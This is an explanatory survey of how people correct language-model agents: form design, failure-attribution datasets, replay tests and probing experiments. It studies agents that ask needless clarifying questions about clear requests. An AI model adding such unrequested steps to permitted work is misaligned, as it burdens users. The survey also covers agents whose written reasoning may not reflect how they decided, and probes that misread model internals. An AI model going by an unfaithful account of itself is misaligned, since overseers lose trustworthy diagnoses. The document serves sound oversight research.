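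When people correct a language-model agent, the scaffold is the most likely source of such errors. A supervisor may believe that the agent can search the archive when the scaffold gives it no tool for that. If the supervisor then writes "It should have checked the archive, but it didn't bother", they are asking for something impossible and blaming a trait the agent may not have. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about the agent's known limitations and periodically showing them its current behavior during training. Their own experiment suggests choosing those examples carefully, because one video was enough to shift preferences. A team that shows correctors a single memorable failure may create the bias it wants to remove. It would be safer to show them a few representative runs and a plain list of the agent's tools.

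### Letting the agent name what it is unsure of

An agent can also direct the corrector's attention before they act. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, using a robot arm that learned from people how to carry a mug across a table. People guiding such a robot by hand find it hard to attend to everything. Someone may keep the mug upright but let its distance from a laptop vary, even though they care about that distance too.

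The paper describes the problem with a model in which people tend to produce movements that they value:

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the value of a feature, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how closely they attended to it during the demonstration. Only the product of β and θ affects the movement. If that product is near zero, the robot cannot tell whether the person didn't care about the feature or didn't attend to it. Written rationales have the same ambiguity. A supervisor who does not mention whether a draft can be recalled may consider that irrelevant or may not have thought of it.

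The proposed method looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, names them and asks the person for new demonstrations. In simulation, this recovered the person's goals faster than asking about features chosen at random. The team then tested this way of asking with 12 people and a real robot. All the participants knew the four objectives, which were to keep the mug level, keep it low over the table, and keep the arm away from people and from the laptop. Each participant worked under three conditions and gave three demonstrations for each of two weak features. The team trained the robot on these and measured how much its choices improved or worsened, as a fraction of the full range of possible rewards.

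| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a demonstration | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed how it would move, then asked | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature it was unsure of, then asked | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature led to an improvement, and the difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. People who watched the robot move often misjudged which feature was weak, so a corrector may not be able to reliably diagnose an agent from its behavior alone.

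Most of the gain came from how the robot used the answers. When it had named a feature, the learning program gave that feature more weight in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that the person had attended to it. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the robot slightly worse (−0.017). When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The question was useful largely because the learning program could use it to identify what each demonstration was about. A team that collects rationales can get the same benefit by storing the question next to the answer.

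When the robot's question named one feature, people controlled the other features less tightly. For instance, when it asked about distance from people, the spread in distance from the laptop was more than three times as large as after a plain request. People also interpreted the question differently, with some demonstrating a safe working distance from the named object and others moving as far from it as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest asking first whether the feature matters, and pairing its name with a picture of the intended behavior.

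The robot in the user study always named the right feature, because the experimenters had chosen it. A language-model agent that writes "I was unsure whether the archived copy counts" may be wrong about why it was unsure, and a supervisor who reads this may adopt the agent's explanation instead of forming their own. Supervisors should therefore write their own account before they see the agent's question. After reading the question, they can add anything they missed, especially exceptions they had not considered.

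### Structured review after a run

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training, and medical and firefighting teams later adopted it. In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (2020), Mai, Khanna and colleagues adapted it for people who assess AI agents. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the assessor then says what should happen, what happened, why, and what they would change.

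Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version of this in a controlled experiment. Sixty-five people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI watched an agent lose a game and looked for problems in its reasoning. The agent chose its moves by searching a tree of predicted future states, and everyone saw a diagram of that tree, which contained ten known bugs. Half the participants answered the review questions, and for each problem they marked a location, a level of certainty and, if they wished, a label. The others marked and described problems however they liked.

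| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs (precision) | 18% | 12% |

The structured group found more of the bugs without becoming less precise, although more reports usually bring more false alarms. The experiment tested the questions, the labels and the rule that people finish one row of the diagram before starting another together, so it does not show which of them made the difference. Even with this help, people missed three quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports did not match any of the ten. They could also see a picture of the agent's actual search. Someone who corrects a language model usually has only its text, so the causes they state will probably be less accurate.

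The review also takes time. In the earlier study, 11 students each reviewed eight points in a game in about 50 minutes, or roughly six minutes per point. At that pace, a supervisor who makes 20 corrections a day would need about two hours to review them all. Full reviews make more sense for a sample of corrections, or for the most serious ones, with a much shorter form for the rest.

### How wording and length change the answer

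"Why?" is an unclear question. Chenhao Tan's 2021 review of the explanations people write for language datasets, *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, noted that annotators can interpret and answer an open "why" only when a more specific question stands in for it. The choice of that question also influences what kind of explanation they give.

In the after-action study, Mai and colleagues sorted participants' remarks by the kind of information they contained. When the facilitator asked what changes people would make to the agent's decisions, 56 of 114 remarks described how to do something, and only two gave a reason for what the agent had done. When the facilitator asked why the agent had acted as it did, 55 of 197 remarks gave such reasons, and eight described how to do something. The questions came in a fixed order and at different moments, so they differed in more than wording.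 Still, people who answer one of these questions evidently seldom answer the other unprompted, so a team that wants to know both how the agent should act and why it acted as it did has to ask both questions.

Asking for a cause separately does not make the answer accurate. The participants also saw a diagram of the agent's search, and several read too much into it. One was certain the agent was trying to destroy a particular enemy base, and another thought it had followed a plan from the beginning. The agent looked only two states ahead, so the diagram could not have shown such a long plan.

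Length limits matter too. Two datasets from the chip company NVIDIA contain preferences between AI responses, along with written justifications. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) limited justifications to one or two sentences, typically 10 to 50 words. The earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had no such limit. Wang, Zeng and colleagues then counted how many justifications in each dataset contained keywords for five qualities, such as "accurate" for correctness.

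| Quality mentioned | HelpSteer2, no such limit | HelpSteer3, one or two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% |
| Verbosity | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Average length in characters | 483 | 215 |

Adding up each column gives the average number of these qualities that a justification mentioned, which fell by a third, from about 2.4 to 1.6. Length fell by more than half, so the shorter justifications were denser but still left reasons out. The newer dataset also contained different tasks, languages and annotators, and keywords miss reasons that people phrase in other ways. But the gap remains if the comparison includes only the newer dataset's general tasks, which annotators from the same contractor handled.

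Instructions also influence the content of justifications in less obvious ways. The HelpSteer3 guidelines told annotators to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". This makes the justifications uniform, but it also removes the most natural way to express doubt or admit a personal reason. The guidelines added that length should normally affect a preference only when two responses tie on everything else. This gives annotators who favor longer answers, as PRISM participants did, a motive to write down another reason. The guidelines also asked annotators to check whether code had enough comments, and 38% of justifications for code mentioned verbosity, compared with 31% for general tasks. The researchers think this instruction is the likely cause of the difference.

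### A short form

These findings favor a form with separate fields, each limited to about one sentence, over a single box with one overall limit. The example answers are for Sam's draft.

| Field | Question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fault | What did the agent do that you changed, and at which step? | It asked me which draft to ship when there was only one. |
| Stated norm | What should it do in cases like this? | List the drafts first, and ask only if several fit. |
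| Exceptions | When would that be the wrong thing to do? | When the only match is an old version. |
| Stated cause, with confidence | What in the agent do you think produced this, and how sure are you, from 0 to 100%? "Don't know" is fine. | It may have counted an archived copy. 30%. |
| Change of mind | What could you learn that would make you withdraw the correction? | That it had no way to list the drafts. |

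The observed fault comes first because it is closest to what the supervisor was paying attention to, and it is the only field they need to complete on the spot. It should describe behavior that anyone can check in the trajectory. Khanna and colleagues follow software engineers in calling a visible bad decision a "failure" and the underlying error a "fault", but here "fault" means only what the supervisor saw. Asking for the step ties the complaint to a place in the record, even though reviewers may disagree about where a run first went wrong.

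The norm needs its own field because people who explain why an agent acted rarely say what it should have done. A separate field also lets a team keep a good rule when the diagnosis turns out to be false. The question includes the words "in cases like this" because a rule that covers only Sam's draft is no use for the next request.

People tend to leave out exceptions unless someone asks. The ARC-AGI-3 players described rules without all their conditions, and a robot could not tell from what its teachers had shown it whether they didn't care about something or hadn't paid attention to it. Unlike a blank space, an answer of "none that I can think of" shows that the supervisor considered whether there were exceptions. If the agent has its own question, this is the place to show it, after the supervisor has answered unaided.

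The stated cause is the answer most likely to be a guess, so the form should make it easy to skip. A confidence figure lets engineers tell a hunch from a firm claim, but a supervisor can be confident and wrong, as was the participant who felt certain about the agent's plan. The figure is most useful once engineers have tested some of the causes. They can then check whether a supervisor who writes 80% is right about four times in five, and use the result to decide how much to trust that person's untested causes.

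The last field is meant to expose beliefs that the supervisor would otherwise take for granted. A supervisor who thinks shipped drafts can be recalled might write "if shipping were final", and a colleague who knows that it is final can correct them before the norm goes any further. If the supervisor writes "if it had no way to list the drafts", an engineer knows to check the scaffold's tools before anyone blames the model.

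The form does not ask for the supervisor's reason, because a question such as "Were you tired?" invites a flattering answer, and a pattern across many corrections is better evidence. The software can record the time, the number of recent interruptions and what was on the screen without taking any of the supervisor's attention. It should also accept first-person answers in every field, so that a supervisor can write "I was tired of being asked".

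## Finding the step that went wrong

In the first field of the form, the supervisor identifies the step that went wrong, and the rest of the rationale depends on that choice. If a supervisor blames step 9 for a mistake the agent made at step 2, the stated norm will cover the wrong situation, and engineers will look for a fault in a computation that worked properly. This is easy to do in long trajectories, because an early mistake may cause no visible trouble until much later.

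### What makes an error decisive

Many later studies use a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a run that failed, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. With Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success:

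step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

The definition is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It separates mistakes that made the agent fail the task from mistakes that did no lasting harm, but it often doesn't identify a single step. Suppose a user again asks an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, but this time the workspace holds a current draft and an outdated one in the archive. The agent ships the outdated one.

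| Step | What the agent does | A replacement that saves the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the whole workspace, archive included, and finds both drafts | Search only the current folder |
| 2 | Picks the top result without opening either draft | Open both and compare their dates |
| 3 | Ships the draft it picked | Ask the user which of the two to ship |

All three steps can meet the definition. Three supervisors could each pick a different step and write a different rule: "don't search the archive", "compare the dates first" or "ask if several drafts fit". Each rule would have prevented the failure in this run, but they would not work equally well elsewhere. The first would stop the agent from finding an archived draft when somebody wanted one.

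Zhang and colleagues settle such cases by choosing the earliest decisive error. That would be step 1, but only if the annotator judges that searching the archive was a mistake. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements makes the run succeed, so one run can have several responsible steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favors the step that introduced an error over steps that passed it on or exposed it. Here that is arguably step 2, since finding both drafts did no harm until the agent picked one blindly.

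The answer also depends on what happens after the replacement. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps become correct too, which makes almost any mistake decisive if it comes before the damage is final. If the same agent carries on instead, it may fail for another reason. Suppose it also has the wrong address for Sam. Fixing only the choice of draft or only the address would not make the run succeed, so no single step would be decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides credit among interacting steps using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each step contributes in combination with the others.

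### Replaying the run

A person reading a trajectory can only estimate whether a different action would have prevented the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading alone cannot show whether an event caused the failure or only occurred alongside it. They want researchers to test an explanation that blames an earlier event by restoring the agent's situation at that point, changing only what the explanation names, and letting the agent continue.

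Canale and Soulis (2026) used a similar procedure in *ReplayRCA* to test how well AI models diagnose failures. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. A second model read each failed run, named a step and proposed one replacement action. Software then restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. It did this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action, as a control, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help.

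repair effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and three of five after its own action, the replacement gets credit for 20 percentage points, not 80.

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures. The best score was 51.3 points, but the differences between models were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When the researchers forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so by then it was often too late. Canale and Soulis note that a repair can work without being made at the earliest cause of the failure. In the example with Sam's two drafts, replays might support all three supervisors.

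Replays are also easy to get subtly wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which a tool failed at random, and restored them. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when the tool failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when it failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the random number sequence that determined when the tool failed. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 matched. A team testing a correction should therefore first replay the uncorrected run and check that it matches the original.

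### One answer or several

When people label faulty steps by reading trajectories, their instructions affect how much disagreement their labels show. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from failed runs of multi-agent systems. They told annotators to choose one agent and one step, even when no agent had made an obvious mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a dataset built from similar systems. Its annotators could mark as many steps as they liked.

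| | Who&When | MP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated runs | 184 | 289 |
| Experts who first judge each run | One of three | All three |
| What they mark | One agent and one step | Every step, as correct or incorrect |
| What they write | Why the run failed | Why each incorrect step was wrong, and the ideal action |
| How the team handles disagreement | Experts discuss it until they agree | Each step receives a consensus rate |
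| Total expert time | About 84 hours | About 346 hours |

The Who&When instructions do not quite match the definition of a decisive error. If several agents made mistakes, annotators had to choose the agent with the most serious one and then find the step among that agent's actions, even though the earliest decisive error could belong to a different agent. The annotators were also unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. They discussed these until everyone was persuaded and then checked one another's work, but the published entry for each run contains only the final answer.

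This matters when researchers use the labels to score models. In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the labeled step in 14.2% of runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models, which found it in 43 to 52% of the shorter runs and 25 to 39% of the longer ones. Some of the steps they picked instead may be ones that an expert could reasonably have chosen.

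The MP-Bench team reports that experts differed about the failing step in "up to about 60% of cases". The team compared the experts two at a time and counted the steps that only one of the two marked as incorrect. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. When only one or two experts marked a step, two of the three possible pairs disagreed about it. The average pair therefore disagreed on two thirds of the remaining 83.9%, or about 56% of the marked steps. A highest rate of about 60% for one pair is consistent with that average, which suggests that the team left out steps that nobody marked.

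The instructions asked only whether each action was correct or incorrect, so the figure counts minor slips as much as the error that ruined the task. Three experts could agree on the decisive error in every run and still produce this rate, so it does not mean that experts blame different steps in 60% of failed runs. Measured agreement is also much higher when the count includes steps that everyone accepts. According to *CatchBench* (2026), annotators of another dataset, AgentProcessBench, reached 89.1% agreement when they labeled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect.

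The consensus rate of a step is the share of annotators who marked it as incorrect. With three experts, a marked step has a rate of 33%, 67% or 100%, and developers can start their repairs with the steps at 100%. The team thinks lower rates mostly reflect different ideas of a correct strategy. In one of their examples, an analyst objects to a step because they expect the agents to start by searching the web, while another accepts it because they consider writing code a reasonable way to start.

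This reading is plausible, and the three experts had between five and more than ten years of relevant experience. But a rate of 33% could also mean that one expert noticed a real fault the others missed, or made a mistake. The written reasons and ideal actions are the best evidence for telling these cases apart. MP-Bench used a language model to merge the experts' texts into one reason and one ideal action per step. This helps when scoring models but can blend strategies that don't belong together, so a team that wants to understand its correctors should keep the original texts.

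### When the annotator is wrong

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear annotator error in TRAIL, a set of 148 agent trajectories in which people marked 841 errors. One annotator wrote that an agent wasted resources by repeating the same web search with an empty string. The trajectory shows two searches, both with real search terms. The first was too specific, and the tool recommended a less specific query. The agent simplified its query and got nine results, so the annotator had marked a sensible adjustment as an error.

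The complaint doesn't match the trajectory, though it sounds reasonable on its own. It would fit a different tool, one that scrolls down a page. An agent elsewhere in TRAIL did call that tool with empty inputs, so the annotator may have confused the two. The scrolling problem was also labeled inconsistently. In one run, the model wrote the same kind of invalid command several times, and the annotations placed the error at the tool's step at first and at the model's step later. Neither disagreement concerns strategy.

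Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and were testing their own product on TRAIL, so they had a reason to look for faulty labels. They also do not estimate how common such contradictions are. But anyone can check the example against the trajectory, and a team can check its own rationales the same way. Most claims about what an agent did are easy to verify, unlike claims about why it acted that way.

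### When a model writes the rationale

A team with thousands of trajectories may ask a language model to find the faulty step and explain it, but models also disagree with each other. *BenchTrace* (2026) used two models to label the type of failure in six kinds of task. Even for failures that both models had found and considered central, their agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Human experts settled the conflicts.

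*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined what models rely on when they name the step that went wrong. One of the datasets it audited was Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Every run therefore has a known faulty step, although *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

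Xu and Gao asked three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, to name the faulty step in 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about finding and moving household objects. With the full trajectory, the models were right in 56 to 59% of runs. When the researchers removed only the agent's written reasoning, accuracy fell by 43.7, 42.1 and 45.7 points, to between 11 and 15%.

The judges evidently relied on what the agent had written about its own actions. That is reasonable if the agent states its mistake openly, for example by saying that a CD will do in place of a cellphone. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the reasoning revealed the error through such statements or through traces of how the dataset's makers had inserted it. Either way, the diagnosis depends on the agent's own account, which may not match how the agent decided. A model's rationale that repeats this account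 does not independently confirm it.

The dataset also contained an accidental clue. The ALFAgent runs continued without written reasoning after the inserted error, so the faulty step was the last one with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and these found the faulty step in 99.7 to 100% of runs, but they had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added relevant reasoning to the later steps without changing the error, the larger model's accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points and the smaller model's by 98 to 99. The accuracy of the untrained commercial judges fell by at most 9 points.

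A model like this could identify the faulty step and explain the error sensibly, even if its choice depended on something missing from the explanation. Its score on the dataset would not show this. A team that uses a model to write rationales can run the same kind of test by adding harmless reasoning after the step the model flagged and checking whether it flags a different one.

Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones people correct in practice. On another dataset, AFTraj, Xu and Gao tested a simple program that used only the words of one step at a time. It found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural errors, which agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The inserted and natural errors came from different mixes of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a team should test its model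 on natural errors before relying on it to explain them.

### Errors the agent would have fixed

Even when a supervisor correctly identifies a mistake, the correction may have been unnecessary. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined errors in 1,259 trajectories of agents that used websites and desktop software. Two language models proposed the error labels, and three researchers checked every one. Of 1,403 errors, the agents recovered from 725 without outside help. The recovery rate was 54.8% in a set of tasks that included desktop software and 32.8% in a set that used only websites. Recovery typically took two or three steps, but once took 78.

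The recovery rate also depended on the model. On the desktop set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Both models are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

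A supervisor who steps in immediately never learns whether the agent would have recovered on its own. If the run then succeeds, the correction appears to have saved it, even though the agent might have fixed the problem itself. The placebo replays in *ReplayRCA* test whether the agent recovers without the correction, but Canale and Soulis deliberately chose failures from which it rarely did, so their results can't show how many everyday corrections are unnecessary.

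Recovery is also hard to predict at the moment of the error. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict it, and the program missed 25% to 41% of the errors that persisted, depending on the agent's model. They did not test what happens when someone acts on such predictions. Waiting to see whether the agent recovers is reasonable when it can undo its next few steps, but not when it is about to ship an outdated draft.

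A correction can reflect a good norm even when it isn't needed for the task to succeed. A needless question about Sam's draft rarely affects whether the task succeeds, but the norm against such questions is about sparing the user the burden of answering them. A test that counts only completed tasks would miss that burden.

### What to record when correctors disagree

When people correct the same run differently, a team should keep a separate entry for each person, with the step they corrected, their reason and their replacement action. It should also record who reviewed the run without objecting, because a consensus rate depends on the total number of reviewers. The record should include the last step each person saw, since someone who stopped the agent at step 2 never saw step 5 and should not count as having accepted it.

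The team can then check each reason against the trajectory and, where possible, replay the run with the original action and with each proposed one.

| What the team finds | What to record |
|---|---|
| A reason misdescribes what the agent did | The false claim and the lines that contradict it. Exclude this objection from the consensus rate unless the person can support it in another way. |
| Both replacements succeed more often than the original action | Two working repairs, each with its own norm. Other cases must decide between the norms. |
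| Only one replacement succeeds more often | One working repair. The other objection may still concern cost, risk or style, so keep its norm. |
| The original action usually succeeds too | A probable self-recovery, with the number of steps it took. |
| Neither replacement helps, and the original action fails | An unexplained failure. The error may lie in another step or in several steps together. |
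| Nobody can replay the run | "Untested", with the number of people who support each view. |

The record should give the number of successes and attempts as well as a verdict. With five replays of each action, a difference of four successes to three could easily be due to chance, and a later reader may want to run more replays.

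## Testing a stated cause inside the agent

A replay can show that a different action would have saved a run, but not why the agent chose its action. To test a stated cause such as "it thought there were two drafts", engineers have to examine what the model computed before it replied. Zavattari and colleagues did this for the error in the Sam example, where the agent asked about a request that was already clear. They considered two possible causes. The model might ask because it represents the request as ambiguous, which they considered the natural suspicion, or it might represent the request as clear and ask anyway.

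### Twin pairs

Each test gave a model a one-line task, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace with three items. The model had to reply in one line, either choosing an item to act on or asking one question. The tests came in twin pairs, with identical instructions but different items in the workspace. Only one item fitted the instruction in the clear twin, while in the ambiguous twin it was unclear which item the user meant. Software compared the two prompts and blocked the test if anything except the item descriptions differed.

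Because twins share the same wording, any difference in the model's behavior or internals between clear and ambiguous requests has to come from the items. Without twins, clear requests might also be longer or more polite, and the difference could come from the wording.

The five models were small and open, with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters. Four of them responded to 84–90% of the clear requests with a question, and the fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4, did so for 36%. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four, also responded with a question to more than 90% of the ambiguous requests. From its replies alone, one would reasonably conclude that it could hardly distinguish the two kinds of request.

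### Two probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each position in the text, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off these numbers. The team trained two probes for each layer, both on the last position of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply:

- The ambiguity probe learned to tell clear requests from ambiguous ones.
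- The decision probe saw only clear requests and learned to tell those where the model went on to ask from those where it acted.

Several checks guarded against false readings. Both twins in a pair went into the same half of the data, so a probe could not be tested on the twin of a case it had learned from. Probes trained on shuffled labels had to perform at chance. So did the ambiguity probe when applied at the end of the instruction, because at that point the model has not yet read the items and the twins are still identical.

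In the middle and late layers of every model, the decision probe could be given one case where the model asked and one where it acted, and it ranked them correctly at least 99.7% of the time. But on Qwen, a program given only the text of the prompt scored 93 to 99%, so the probe may just have picked up features of the prompt that go along with asking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, adds that later layers may never use the information a probe finds.

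In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for a truthfulness probe in a model that labeled statements true or false. When they removed internal features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on, up to 27% of the answers flipped. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

### Changing the activations

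To find out what a model uses, researchers can change its activations during a run and see whether the action changes. This is an activation intervention. A probe's weights define a direction *d* in the space of activations, scaled to length 1. If *h* is the list of activations, its position along that direction is *d*·*h*. The intervention moves this position to a target *t* and leaves everything at right angles to *d* as it was:

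new *h* = *h* + (*t* − *d*·*h*) *d*

Let *q* be the average position in training cases where the model asked needlessly, and *a* the average position where it acted. The team used two targets:

moderate change: *t* = *a*

strong change: *t* = *a* + (*a* − *q*)

For example, if *q* is 4 and *a* is −2, the targets are −2 and −8. The moderate change moves an error to the position of a typical direct action, and the strong change moves it twice as far.

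The team chose the layer and strength using training cases, then tested them once on held-out cases in which the agent had asked a needless question. A case counted as flipped if the model now favored opening its reply with an action.

| Model | Depth of the layer | Held-out errors | Flipped by moderate change | Flipped by strong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 74 | 20% | 97% |
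| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 76 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 79 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 81 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 24 | 75% | 100% |

Random directions at the same layers flipped nothing, but this test can't exclude that some other push of the same size would work too. Cases where the model asked and cases where it acted have nearly the same average position along a random direction, so the procedure hardly moved the activations. The team also tried random directions only with the moderate change, so the fair comparison is with the 12 to 75% that the moderate change flipped. Qwen's full replies under the strong change are better evidence, because it acted on the correct item 95% of the time, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to achieve.

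These flips show where the decision can be changed but not what led to it, because pushing the model toward acting at the last moment could work regardless of why it was inclined to ask. To test the supervisor's explanation, the team had to change the model's representation of ambiguity.

### The obvious cause against the results

The ambiguity probe's score is negative when it classifies a request as clear and positive when it classifies it as ambiguous. On Qwen, the average score was −2.22 when the model asked needlessly and −2.65 when it acted. So the model represented the request as clear in both situations, and almost as strongly when it asked. In the four models that asked most, the average score for needless questions was 65 to 84% as far from zero as the average for direct actions.

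The team then moved the activations in Qwen and gemma along the ambiguity direction. If these models asked questions because they took the request to be ambiguous, pushing toward "clear" should have stopped the questions. It stopped at most 1 of 74 on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma. Pushing toward "ambiguous" in cases where the model had acted should have produced questions, but it did so in none of 13 cases on Qwen and 1 of 12 on gemma. Because this second test had so few cases, its true rates could be as high as 23% on Qwen and 35% on gemma.

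The explanation "It thought the request was ambiguous" therefore looks false for four of the five model families. The evidence is strongest for Qwen and gemma. The team did not report this intervention for OLMo or Mistral-Nemo, so the evidence for those two is the probe's scores and the fact that the ambiguity and decision directions are almost at right angles.

Phi-4, by contrast, had an average score of −12 when it asked needlessly and −41 when it acted, so its needless questions lay only 29% as far from the boundary as its actions. Phi-4 tended to ask when the request was less clear to it. Even then, its average score stayed on the "clear" side, so it is better described as less sure than as judging the request ambiguous. The team didn't intervene on Phi-4's ambiguity direction either, so this uncertainty may have accompanied the questions without causing them.

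The same explanation for a needless question would be false for Qwen and closer to the truth for Phi-4, though a supervisor who watched both models ask it would have no reason to explain them differently. Engineers who have confirmed a stated cause on one model therefore need to test it again when they switch to another, even if the norm stays the same.

### When an intervention does nothing

A failed intervention can mean that the model doesn't use the information, or that the probe found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed how easily the second can happen. They trained probes to read a person's year of birth from the activations of Llama-2-7B, a model in which earlier researchers had found a direction that affects the year it gives. For each probe, they replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked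 whether the model's answer moved toward the other person's decade of birth.

The ordinary probe predicted birth years most accurately, but swapping values along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no change to the model. A probe with a penalty on large weights predicted less accurately, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1. Swapping along a direction chosen only for its effect on the answer cut it to 6.4.

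The reason lies in how such a probe sets its weights. For each independent direction in the data:

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance of the direction + penalty)

If the activations hardly vary along a direction, the divisor is tiny. A small accidental covariance then produces a huge weight, and the probe points toward something the model may never use. The penalty keeps the divisor from getting too small.

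Emneby and colleagues studied probes that predict quantities, whereas the ambiguity probe sorts cases into two groups, so their result is a reason for caution about the Qwen and gemma experiments but doesn't refute them. It also weakens the argument that two probes at right angles must have found two separate things. In a small test model, the ordinary probe's directions lay at almost 90 degrees to the ones that controlled the output, although both concerned the same variable.

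Another gap is that the intervention changed only the last position of the prompt, and the model could have used its reading of the items at an earlier position. A stronger test would search for the ambiguity direction by its effect on the reply and also change it at the positions where the model reads the items.

Changing what a model represents sometimes changes what it does. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had larger models play repeated two-player games and altered their representation of the opponent's strategy. In about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, the model's choices moved toward those it made against an opponent who played the strategy now represented. One of the models stayed close to chance in a poker game. The effect was weak, but it means the null result on Qwen and gemma may not hold for other models or tasks.

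The ambiguity probe's scores show that when the model asked its question, its activations contained information about whether the request was clear. This result holds whether or not the intervention found the right direction.

### Knowing that a tool is needed and not calling it

Researchers call this pattern the knowing-doing gap, and it also appears in how models use tools. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They also had each model answer every question ten times without the tool, and counted the tool as necessary for that model on any question it failed even once.

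The models either skipped a tool they needed or called one they didn't need in 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions. On arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B failed to use a calculator it needed in 39.0% of all cases, while Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38.2%.

Cheng and colleagues also trained two probes, one for whether the model needed the tool and one for whether it would call it. For two of the models, they compared whether each case actually required the tool, what the first probe indicated, and whether the model called the tool. Most errors arose between the probe's reading and the action, and many occurred where the probe's confidence was high. In the late layers, just before the reply, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, including in a model with 70 billion parameters.

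This case closely parallels the one about needless questions, but "knowing" means less here. The probe learned from labels that record whether the model could solve the problem. Long multiplications are harder and also look harder, so on arithmetic the probe may have detected the problem's difficulty rather than the model's assessment of itself. The probe was generally less accurate on factual questions, where the wording reveals little about difficulty. When the team moved the activations along the action direction, it corrected 66 to 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and task. But it did not intervene on the representation of need, and it describes that part of its evidence as correlational. The intervention on Qwen and gemma, despite its weaknesses, is the kind of test missing here.

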